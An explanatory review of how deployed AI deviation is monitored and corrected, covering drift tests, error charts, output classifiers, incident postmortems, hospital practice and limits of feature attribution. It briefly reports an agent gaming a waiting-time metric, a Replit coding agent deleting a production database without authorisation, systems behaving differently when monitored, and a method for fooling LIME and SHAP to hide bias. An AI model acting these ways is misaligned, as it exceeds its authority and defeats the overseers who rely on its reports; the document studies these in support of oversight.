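# Can transparency, accountability and certification detect and correct deviation of deployed AI systems?

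## What counts as deviation, and what does it take to catch and correct it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in everyday use can behave in ways that its makers or users did not intend, or that the law does not allow. A chatbot may misstate its owner's rules, and a medical program may grow less accurate as its patients change. Three broad kinds of measure are meant to detect and correct such deviation. Transparency lets people see what a system does, through monitoring, explanation, disclosure and audit (an examination by someone other than the builders). Accountability gives particular people or organisations the duty to watch, report, repair and pay. Certification covers mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement, and formal assessment against laws or technical standards.

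The model is seldom the only part of an AI system that can go wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, distinguishes a machine-learning model, a function learned from data, from the larger system that makes it useful. A deployed system is the whole product in use: the model, its instructions, filters, tools and data sources, and the software that routes requests among them. The provider develops the system and places it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work.

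A hypothetical hospital deploys a triage system whose model sorts emergency patients into a fast queue and a slow one. The emergency department sees 1,000 patients a week, about 100 of whom turn out to need urgent care. The provider's specification (a precise statement of what the system must do) requires the system to send at least 90 of every 100 urgent patients to the fast queue. In tests before purchase, it sent 92. Then a neighbouring hospital closes, many more patients over 75 arrive, and the figure falls to 80. The model was trained mostly on younger patients and relies heavily on temperature, but older people with a serious infection often have no fever.

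### Deviation from what?

Deviation is behaviour that departs from a stated reference, and the hospital could use at least four references. The system deviates from its specification, because it achieves 80 and the specification requires 90. It does not deviate from the version that the testers evaluated, because the model is the same file and would have sent the same feverless 84-year-old to the slow queue on the day of the tests. It also meets the provider's policy if that policy only restricts the product to adults. The law may forbid worse service for older people, and whether the system complies could be disputed. If the provider then lowers the score that a patient needs for the fast queue, the system will meet its specification again but will no longer match the evaluated version.

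*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) describes a specification for ordinary software as a set of invariants, facts about a program's behaviour that hold whatever the input. It also points out that code is exact, whereas laws and public policies are imprecise, often on purpose, so a program can provably keep all its invariants and still leave room for dispute about whether it keeps the law. The hospital's floor is looser than an invariant, because only the rate of misplaced patients over many cases can breach it.

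AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with software tools, need an even looser reference for judging deviation, because the same agent may approach the same task differently from one run to the next. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) therefore proposes repeated runs to establish how much behaviour normally varies before calling a change drift.

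The reference usually cannot be the system's own log. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Suppose two runs leave identical records but only one has departed from its goal. A monitor that reads only the record must return the same verdict for both, so it gets one wrong. In the paper's everyday example, a complete-looking bibliography entry may cite a real paper or one that does not exist, and rereading the bibliography cannot settle which. Similarly, the hospital's log of temperatures and scores cannot settle whether the system has deviated until someone adds what happened to the patients. The proof rules out a monitor that is always right, but an imperfect one can still be useful because real records often hold clues that go along with failure.

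Li and colleagues cite a similar legal case. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip, which the airline did not allow. The statement looks fine on its own, and a reader can tell that it is wrong only by checking the airline's fare rules. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, but the tribunal rejected the argument.

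### Where deviations come from

Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, or in how inputs relate to correct answers, that changes its performance. The hospital's older patients are a change in inputs. If instead a new virus made a mild cough a bad sign, the charts could look much the same while the correct answers changed. Researchers call this concept drift. Naveed and colleagues found that only two of 94 sources monitor it, probably because detecting it requires true outcomes as well as inputs. Many other changes are harmless. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023) mention in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* that newer cars may accelerate differently and come in different colours. Presumably only the acceleration matters to a self-driving program, but a statistical test for change will detect both.

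Somebody may also alter the system, with or without changing the model itself. Kroll and colleagues note that one line of code can have radically different meanings depending on the version of a single piece of software it relies on. If the hospital's new records program sent temperatures in Fahrenheit to a model built for Celsius, every patient would appear to have a fever. A silent update is a change that a provider makes to a system's behaviour without public disclosure tied to a named version and date. Outsiders may have no way of knowing that it happened.

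Other flaws are present from the start but go unnoticed until a particular use exposes them. Kroll and colleagues describe the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that went into use on the basis of its manufacturer's claims. A subtle software bug allowed unsafe doses, leading to six accidents and three deaths. Reviewers found that overconfident engineers and operators had failed to recognise the problem even after several accidents. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, remained for two years in code that anyone could read. Testing is inherently limited in catching such flaws because testers can try only a finite number of inputs, and most programs accept vastly more.

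Attack and misuse are different because someone is looking for the weak spot. Kroll and colleagues describe back doors, which are hidden modifications that make a program misbehave on special inputs known only to the attacker. Gaming is milder and needs no technical skill. If word spread that the phrase "chest pain" gets patients into the fast queue, more of them would use it.

Finally, an agent may reach its goal by means that nobody intended. An agent told to shorten waiting times in the hospital's queue could mark patients as "seen" when a nurse greets them, which would improve the figures without getting anyone treated sooner. Naveed and colleagues warn that monitoring only an agent's final response can miss an unsafe action that led to a correct answer, so the monitor has to follow the steps as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends comparing each action's target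 and purpose with what the agent has authority to do, as well as looking for suspicious commands. Li and colleagues cite a real case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database without authorisation during a freeze on code changes.

These sources overlap. The hospital's model was always weak on older patients without a fever, but that weakness only began to matter because of drift. Identifying the source is still useful because the remedies differ.

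### From the first sign to a working repair

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. Correction also requires deciding who may act and checking that the action worked, which the list leaves implicit. In the hospital, the steps are as follows.

Staff first have to observe the system by recording its inputs, its scores and what later happened to each patient. Programs keep useful logs only if someone has written them to do so, and Kroll and colleagues add that anyone with access can rewrite a log afterwards. Different organisations may also hold different parts of the evidence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) describes developers tracking drift while the adopting organisations check clinical safety, and it names data silos as an obstacle. In the invented case, the provider holds the model and the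 hospital holds the outcomes, so neither can compute the figure of 80 on its own.

The next step is to compare the weekly count with the reference. If the true rate were still 90 in 100, chance would typically move the count by about three in either direction, so a count of 80 in a single week is unlikely to be due to chance. A fall to 88 would take about 25 weeks of data to distinguish from chance as clearly.

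Then someone has to find the cause. Breaking the missed patients down by age and temperature would point to people over 75 without a fever and rule out the records program. A fault in one part of a system often shows up in another, so it helps to see the whole system at this point. Naveed and colleagues split a production system into five layers, from data preparation to the business that uses the output, and found no source that covers monitoring all five. They also found that the literature covers detecting problems much more fully than diagnosing or fixing them.

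The next step is to assign the decision about how to respond, without which even a technically good monitor can be wasted. The hospital can stop using the model immediately, but it depends on the provider, which does not run the ward, to retrain it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that a hazard may remain after it is detected if nobody has usable authority to intervene. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), on the software development life cycle, lists reasonable options for whoever holds that authority: continue, retrain, roll back to an earlier version, fall back on a simpler method, or escalate.

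Acting means choosing whichever of those options suits the cause. Rollback, the standard remedy for a bad update, would not help the hospital, because the model never changed. A sensible corrective action (any step that ends or limits a deviation) would be for nurses to triage everyone over 75 by hand until the provider has adjusted the model.

The last step is to check the repair, ideally against every reference and not only the one that revealed the deviation. Lowering the score that older patients need might bring the rate back above 90 but also fill the fast queue with people who could have waited, delaying the urgent patients behind them. The adjusted model also differs from the one the testers evaluated.

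Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and nine report an evaluation in live production. Practitioners seem aware of this gap. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes their repeated calls for guidance on methods.

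### Four numbers for judging success

The detection rate is the share of deviating cases that a monitor flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it wrongly flags. Judging a monitor requires knowing both rates and how rare the deviation is. Suppose the hospital installs a second program to flag urgent patients whom the model has put in the slow queue, and 20 of the week's 1,000 patients are such cases. With a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the program flags 18 of the 20, and also 49 of the other 980. Nearly three alarms in four are false, so nurses may well stop reading them.

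Adding monitors can make this worse. Shen and colleagues note that watching many metrics raises the risk of both false alarms and missed problems, and can overwhelm engineers. Twenty independent daily checks, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would raise at least one false alarm on about 64 per cent of normal days.

Time to detection runs from the start of a deviation until someone notices it, and time to correction runs from then until a check confirms that the deviation has ended. Suppose a deviation starts when the neighbouring hospital closes on 1 March. Staff match scores with outcomes every six weeks, so they notice it on 12 April, and the repair passes its check on 10 May. Over those ten weeks the system sends about 100 more urgent patients to the slow queue than the specification permits. Weekly matching would have spared about 50 of them. A better statistical test would have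 spared almost none, because the delay in detection came from waiting for scores to be matched with outcomes.

For agents, the question becomes how many steps to allow between checks. Li and colleagues show that if each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then a run of *L* steps is entirely correct with probability at least *p* to the power *L*. With *p* at 0.95, this lower bound drops below one half after 13 steps. The numbers are illustrative, and an agent that repairs its own mistakes will do better. Regardless of the numbers, their advice to check before any action that nobody can undo still holds, because detecting a mistake such as a deleted database quickly does little good if the damage is permanent.

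### Which measure serves which step

Transparency mainly helps with the early steps of observing, comparing and finding the cause. Accountability is meant to ensure that someone is assigned the decision and that action is taken, and it also gives someone a reason to look for deviation. Certification sets the reference and checks the system against it before use, and in principle it can also check the repair. Described this way, each measure needs the others, and the idea that they are complements comes from two 2017 sources.

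Kroll and colleagues argued against the then dominant view among legal scholars that transparency would make automated decisions accountable. Disclosure of source code, they wrote, is "often neither necessary" nor sufficient, for four reasons. Some rules have to stay secret, such as the signs that tax inspectors look for. Outside testing reveals too little about a system that wasn't designed to be tested. If a program uses random numbers, as in a lottery, even full disclosure cannot show that nobody reran it until the person they wanted won. And some systems may change before anyone finishes reading the code. They propose building evidence into the system from the start, because later review by courts and overseers depends on it. For example, before an agency knows who the applicants are, it could publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its rule without revealing it, like a sealed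 envelope. The agency could later prove that it applied that rule to everyone.

Kim (2017) replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* that the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code, so technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes. The objection is a good one, and Kroll and colleagues partly concede it by accepting that applying a rule consistently does not make it a good rule. The invented triage model fails older patients because it applies exactly the same rule to every patient.

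Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017) reach a similar conclusion about explanation in *Accountability of AI Under the Law*. They argue that courts usually want to know which factors affected a decision and whether changing one would have changed the result. An investigator can often find this out without reading any code by testing the system from outside, for instance by resubmitting the 84-year-old's chart with the age set to 44. The paper also compares explanation with theoretical guarantees and statistical evidence. Theoretical guarantees are the gold standard where people can fully formalise both the problem and the solution, but in most cases they cannot. Statistical evidence can reveal errors that appear only in aggregate, like the fall from 92 to 80, but it cannot assign blame for one patient's case and is available only after harm has occurred. Explanation suits loosely specified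 problems, though it takes engineering effort and depends on stored data about each decision.

Both works argue from the nature of the tools, and neither tests a combination of them on a running system. Different tools can also fail at the same point. Li and colleagues observe that adding monitors that read the same record does not resolve the original ambiguity, and the same problem could apply to transparency, accountability and certification. If the monitor, the auditor and the certifier all rely on the hospital's log of temperatures and scores, and nobody has checked that log against what happened to the patients, all three can pass the system while it still misses one urgent patient in five.

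## Can automated monitoring notice deviation in a running system?

An automated monitor is a program that checks a deployed system while it runs. It can check every case, which no team of reviewers could do, but it needs something to compare the system with. Engineers usually give it data from a period when the system worked well, correct answers as they become available, or examples of bad output.

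### Comparing current data with a reference sample

A drift test compares a current sample of a measurement with a reference sample from a period when the system worked well, so engineers can run it without knowing the correct answers. They calculate the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If that probability is below a threshold chosen beforehand, often 5 per cent, the monitor raises an alarm.

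The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common choice for numbers such as age. If the invented hospital compares 1,000 emergency patients from before its neighbour closed with 1,000 from the week after, the test calculates, for every age, the share of each sample that is that age or younger. It then finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 80 per cent of the earlier patients were 75 or younger and only 70 per cent of the later ones are, the gap is at least 0.10. With samples of this size, chance produces a gap above about 0.06 only one time in 20, so the monitor raises an alarm. The chi-squared test makes a similar comparison for categories, such as the type of scanner. Both tests also work on outputs, such as the share of patients whom the model sends to the fast queue.

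The hospital would get this alarm about five weeks before it next matched scores with outcomes. However, the alarm shows only that the patients are older, not that the model handles them badly. The test would also miss concept drift, such as a new virus that changes what a mild cough means. With 100,000 patients in each sample, a gap of about 0.006 would trigger an alarm, even though a difference that small may not matter.

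### Tracking errors as true answers arrive

Error tracking relies on true answers, which researchers call labels. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) sets out two tests that use them. The first checks whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerated amount from its level before deployment, and the second checks whether it is below a fixed minimum. In the hospital, the first test would measure the fall from the 92 in 100 recorded in the purchase tests, and the second would use the specification's minimum of 90.

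Such tests need many labels when errors are rare. Suppose a system's error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent. A team that wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing the rise, and accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, needs about 1,400 labelled cases. These would contain 28 errors on average at the old rate and 42 at the new one. If the team raises an alarm at 37 or more errors, it has about a 5 per cent chance of doing so at the old rate and about an 80 per cent chance at the new one. If the team labels only 1 per cent of decisions, the system makes about 140,000 decisions before the team has enough labels, with about 1,400 more errors than at the old rate. This assumes that the team knows the old rate exactly. If it has to estimate the old rate from a sample of the same size, it needs about 3,000 labelled cases in each sample.

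Nobody knows in advance when a rise will begin, so testing fixed batches is awkward: a small batch may not show the rise, and a large one may mix in cases from before it. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates after every label instead. It keeps a running total that starts at zero and never goes below it:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if case $t$ was an error and 0 if not, and $k$ is an allowance set between the old error rate and the rate the team wants to detect. For a rise from 2 to 3 per cent, a suitable $k$ is about 0.0247, so each error adds about 0.975 to the total and each correct answer subtracts about 0.025. At the old rate, the total tends to fall back to zero. At the new rate, it climbs by about 5 per 1,000 cases, and the chart raises an alarm once the total crosses a limit.

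A lower limit detects a rise sooner but causes more false alarms. With a limit of 10, the alarm comes roughly 1,500 labelled cases after the rise, and false alarms occur about once in 35,000 cases. With a limit of 5, the alarm comes after about 600 cases, but false alarms occur about once in 3,000.

A chart can track a model's performance only on cases where the correct answer is already known. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months. The hospital has to wait a long time before it can score a prediction. Labelling cases by hand is quicker but expensive.

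### Screening each output

Drift tests and error charts detect changes across many cases, whereas a screening classifier is meant to catch individual bad outputs, such as an answer that reveals somebody's medical history. The classifier is a second model, which engineers train on examples of acceptable and unacceptable output. They then choose a score above which it blocks an output or sends it to a reviewer. Some classifiers also check the monitored model's written reasoning, and some monitors hand control to a backup system as well as raising an alarm.

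The false alarms that troubled the hospital's nurses become a much bigger problem when deviations are rarer. Suppose that 100 of a million interactions are deviations, and that the classifier catches 90 per cent of deviations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of normal interactions. It raises 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is real. Checking them all, at two minutes each, would take about 340 hours. For half the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 while the classifier still caught 90 per cent of deviations. A second classifier with the original two rates, applied only to the alerts, would leave 81 true alerts and about 100 false ones. This assumes that the two classifiers make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if engineers trained them on the same examples.

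The classifier can change too. It may be a language model, often called a judge, that scores outputs against a written rubric. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the judge's developer may update the underlying model, or somebody may revise the rubric. Alerts could then rise even though the clinical system has stayed the same. The paper suggests re-scoring a fixed set of cases that clinicians have already labelled, because a change in those scores means the judge has changed. A fixed set gives little evidence of how well the judge handles current patients' cases, so clinicians also need to review fresh cases, including some where the judge accepted the output, because the rubric may omit an important harm.

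### What monitors caught and missed in running services

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, counted how often monitors detect a problem before people do. They used hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, such as the one that offers OpenAI's models, and an equal number in its other cloud services, all from the company's internal records for June 2020 to February 2024.

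| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors raised | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigation (undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |

The false-alarm figures are shares of alarms, whereas the 1 per cent in the example above is a share of normal interactions, so they are not comparable. The study also covers only incidents that somebody or something noticed, so 38.3 per cent is not the share of all faults that monitors missed.

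Immaturity probably explains part of the gap. At the time, 45.9 per cent of the generative AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The monitors were also less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors raised, compared with 74 for other services.

How easily a monitor can detect a fault also depends on the type of fault. One monitor in the study raises an alarm if more than 4 per cent of calls to a service fail within an hour. Failed calls are easy to detect automatically because they leave error messages, whereas a wrong answer looks like any other answer. Among the high-severity incidents that Chen and colleagues classified by hand, 14.5 per cent involved a service that ran normally but returned bad output, and users often found these. Some were malfunctions of the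 content filters, which let harmful text through or blocked acceptable requests. The remaining incidents were slow or unavailable services and failed deployments, which ordinary monitors are much better at detecting. People therefore probably find well over 38.3 per cent of the incidents that involve bad output, although the study gives no separate figure.

Chen and colleagues found that engineers mitigated incidents faster when monitors detected them than when people reported them. A monitor's alarm often identifies the faulty service and links to a troubleshooting guide. A user who reports gibberish output can't tell engineers where the fault is, because faulty chips, wrong settings and code bugs can all produce it.

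Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three infrastructure faults made the answers of its Claude models worse in August and September 2025. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic among servers made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests. The second fault, a wrong setting from 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third arose when an update to the code that picks each next word removed an old workaround, which exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most likely word.

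Anthropic's usual checks missed these errors. The company runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers make spot checks, and tries changes on small groups first. It says the evaluations did not pick up what users were noticing because they were noisy and because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users had not reported. Users began complaining in early August, but their complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal feedback. Anthropic began investigating only in late August, prompted by how frequent and persistent the complaints had become. It deployed the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. Later complaints about another model, Opus 3, led it to undo the word-picking change there too.

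An average score is a poor way to detect this fault. If, for example, every misrouted answer lost 20 points out of 100, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the average by only 0.16 points. But the harm was concentrated, because a user whose request had once reached the wrong server was likely to be sent back there. About 30 per cent of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one misrouted message. Comparing scores server by server might well have revealed the fault sooner. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on its production systems.

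Users were again the first to notice in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes to the product around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session left idle for more than an hour, which made Claude seem forgetful. On 16 April, engineers added an instruction to keep answers short, and this made Claude's code worse.

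At first, neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems users had reported. Two unrelated experiments made the deletion bug hard for staff to reproduce. The instruction about length had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3 per cent drop appeared only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations during the investigation. Anthropic says it was able to find the faults because users sent specific, reproducible examples. Testing the model directly through its programming interface would not have revealed them, because that interface was unaffected.

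### What practitioners say they lack

The report by Rao and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that these difficulties are widespread. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, with 33 federal specialists, 26 outside experts and 157 members of the institute's AI consortium, and reviewed 87 papers. It sorted monitoring into six categories and listed the gaps and difficulties raised in the workshops and papers for each.

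| Category | What it measures | What is missing or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Baselines and alarm thresholds; good sets of true answers; detecting drift |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Joining up logs from separate machines; tracking costs beyond computing |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact | Research on how each changes the other; knowing who the users are and what they intend |
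| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Detecting a system that behaves differently when monitored |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and policies | Tracking breaches of terms of service; keeping up with changing rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | Measures of benefit; following freely downloadable models after release |

The report's longest list is for human factors, which made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature. Participants doubted that asking users more often would help, because they expected people to ignore automatic pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. That would make it hard to tell a real decline from the usual complaints, as Anthropic found.

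Other gaps apply across the categories, including a lack of guidance on methods and little incentive for companies to share what their monitors find. One participant said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. The report collects statements from practitioners and papers without testing any monitor, so it cannot show how much each gap matters.

### Hospitals, and predictions that change the outcome

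Hospitals should be well placed to monitor AI, since they eventually learn what happened to many of their patients. Yet according to a 2026 review, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, only 58.1 per cent of a national sample of US hospitals monitored their AI after installing it in 2024, and most of those had no continuous drift detection.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) gives a rare account of daily practice. The team at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, runs 17 radiology programs that process more than 10,000 sets of images a week. Automatic alerts report crashes and high memory use each day. Every week, staff check control charts, which plot a count against its usual range, and compare scanner settings and patient characteristics with the data used in development. The weekly counts showed that two programs had stopped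 running. In one case, technologists had changed the label on a type of scan, so the images no longer reached the program. In the other, somebody had changed the technical architecture. The team corrected the routing for one program and retired the other.

These monitors were good at detecting when a program had stopped. A person still has to spot the error when a program runs normally but outlines the wrong part of an organ, and Cook and colleagues rely mainly on staff to report such cases. They give no detection or false-alarm rates for the monitors.

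People can spot such errors only if they still check the software's output. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper on British practice, considers software that reports apparently normal X-rays without a radiologist. This rules out the usual audits, which look for discrepancies between reports. The paper suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that the software calls normal. This would supply the missing labels, but noticing a small rise in errors can take a large number of them, as the earlier calculation shows.

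Even complete outcome data can be misleading, because doctors act on predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure does not drop, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

The effect can be large. Suppose 125 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment, and the model flags 200 patients, including 100 of the 125. Its sensitivity, the share of deteriorating patients it flags, is 80 per cent, and its positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are correct, is 50 per cent. Doctors then act on the alerts and prevent 60 of those 100 deteriorations. The records now contain 65 deteriorations, 40 of them flagged, so the model's sensitivity appears to be 62 per cent and its positive predictive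 value 20 per cent. An error chart would therefore raise an alarm, even though the model had helped doctors prevent 60 deteriorations.

Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this effect. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 0.16, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40 per cent of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65 per cent, although the model had not changed. They propose a correction:

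$$\text{true positive predictive value} = P(D \mid A) - \frac{CE(M)}{P(A)}$$

$P(D \mid A)$ is the observed share of flagged patients who deteriorate, $P(A)$ is the share of patients the model flags, and $CE(M)$ is the change the model causes in the overall deterioration rate. In the example, the model lowers that rate from 12.5 to 6.5 per cent, so $CE(M)$ is −0.06. The formula gives 0.20 + 0.06/0.20 = 0.50, which is the true value.

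$CE(M)$ is hard to find because nobody sees how many patients would have deteriorated without the model. Ansari and colleagues estimate it from how well the treatment works and how much more often doctors now give it. The estimate is right only if the hospital has recorded every factor that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates, which no test can confirm. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient, and the evidence for it comes from simulations. Other researchers had earlier proposed a cumulative-sum chart that allows for treatment, but in simulations it became less effective as doctors trusted the model more.

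A hospital can get clean labels before launch by running a silent trial, in which the model makes predictions about real patients but staff don't see them. Once doctors start using the model, the hospital could instead withhold its predictions for a few randomly chosen patients. Ansari and colleagues note that this becomes hard to justify ethically when the model is part of standard care.

Conversely, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025) shows that a model can keep its accuracy after deployment while its use harms patients. For example, a model might predict which patients will die even with intensive treatment. If doctors withhold treatment from those patients, some who could have lived will die, and each of those deaths will appear in the records as a correct prediction.

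## Do explanations of its outputs show that a system is deviating?

Drift tests and error charts can show that something has changed, but not why a system gave a particular output. An explanation should give that reason, possibly long before anyone knows whether the output was right. Engineers can calculate how much each input contributed to an output, read the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, or analyse the model's internal activity. In each case, the explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it identifies what actually produced the output, not just a plausible reason.

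### Scores for each input

Feature attribution gives each input, or feature, a score for its contribution to one output. A popular method called SHAP uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. The score for feature $i$ out of $n$ features is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

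$N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. $v(S)$ is the model's average output when the features in $S$ have this patient's values and the others vary as they do in a reference group. The bracket is the change in this output from adding feature $i$ to $S$, and the fraction weights each change so that the sum is an average over every order in which the features could be added.

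Suppose the hospital's triage model uses only age and temperature, and it scores the 84-year-old who has no fever.

| Features fixed at this patient's values | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.30 |
| Age | 0.40 |
| Temperature | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.12 |

Adding age raises the score by 0.10 if it comes first and by 0.02 if it comes after temperature, so its contribution is the average, +0.06. Adding temperature lowers the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.28 if it comes after age, so its contribution is −0.24. The two contributions sum to −0.18, which is the difference between this patient's score of 0.12 and the overall average of 0.30.

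This explanation is correct, since the patient did go to the slow queue because of a normal temperature. Whether it reveals a fault depends on who reads it. A specialist in older patients would know not to be reassured by a normal temperature, but someone else might think that having no fever is a good reason to wait.

### False cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who don't know what to look for. They trained image models to rely on a false cue. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so a model for estimating bone age learned to rely on the tag. They also used striped patterns and blurred backgrounds as cues, and ran the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

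Attribution maps, which highlight influential pixels, usually picked out the tag when an image contained one, but they also tended to highlight it when the model did not rely on it. Someone who had never thought about tags might look only at images without one, and Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps then fail to reveal the problem. Their measurements are less clear-cut. For three of the four attribution methods, maps from the defective and sound models had a similarity of 0.32 to 0.42 in the tag tests, and the paper describes scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity. The maps did differ, but a user would still have to recognise the difference as a sign of a fault.

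In the paper's study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, explanations generally did not show that a model was defective. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a model that identifies dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Those who saw a defective model's predictions without an explanation gave it a median of 4. With an explanation but no warning about false cues, the median was 3, the middle of the scale. Among participants who were warned, only one type of explanation lowered the median to 2, the type that measures how much a model depends on a concept the user has named in advance.

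*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may effectively detect unknown false cues. Both papers concern older models, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their findings extend beyond images.

### What the scores leave out

Even a user who knows which feature to check can misread its score. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines methods that, like SHAP, have two properties. Completeness means that the scores add up to the difference between the output being explained and the average output, as they did for the 84-year-old. Linearity means that if a model adds a separate contribution from each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own contribution.

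A simple case shows why these properties cause trouble. Suppose a model adds a contribution $g(\text{age})$ to one from temperature. The two properties then fix the score for age:

$$\phi_{\text{age}} = g(84) - \text{average of } g \text{ over the reference group}$$

This formula does not depend specifically on how $g$ behaves just below or above 84. Age could get a score of +0.06 whether the model gives slightly older patients more priority or less. Likewise, a score of zero does not mean that age has no effect.

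Bilodeau and colleagues prove more generally that, for any class of models about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no rule that uses only such scores can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the output responds to a change in a feature. This is a worst-case result, and the scores are reliable for some simple models, such as linear ones. But the paper also reports that they failed on average in experiments with eight standard datasets. It recommends the more direct approach of running the model many times with the feature changed.

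A provider could also build a model so that explanations of its outputs look innocent. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how to do this against SHAP and against LIME, which fits a simple model to the original model's behaviour around a single case. Both methods run the model being explained on altered copies of a case, and these often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that used only race or sex to judge real cases but ignored both when judging altered copies. When they tested one on records of defendants in Florida, LIME gave the top score to an irrelevant feature instead of race in every test case, and SHAP did so in 84 per cent.

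The disguise hid the reason for each decision, but anyone who compared the predictions for Black defendants with those for other defendants would have seen the bias without an explanation. The version built to fool LIME agreed with the undisguised racist classifier on every real test case, and the version built to fool SHAP agreed on 91 per cent.

*SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against attacks of this kind. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) identifies a limit that applies even to honest providers. When features tend to move together, as two measures of blood pressure do, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Two equally accurate models might each rely on a different measure. A faithful ranking must then put a different measure first for each model, but a stable ranking must keep the same order for both. Leaving the two measures unranked would avoid the conflict,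 but the ranking would then be incomplete.

This limits a use of attribution that Shen and colleagues describe, in which a monitor detects shifts in a model's top features and a person checks whether those shifts make sense. Routine retraining might change the top feature from one blood-pressure measure to the other, even though the system treats almost every patient as it did before.

### Reasoning that a language model writes

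Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving an answer. A person or a second model can read this text for signs of misbehaviour, but it may not describe what produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when information from the prompt reaches the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when some of that information bypasses them.

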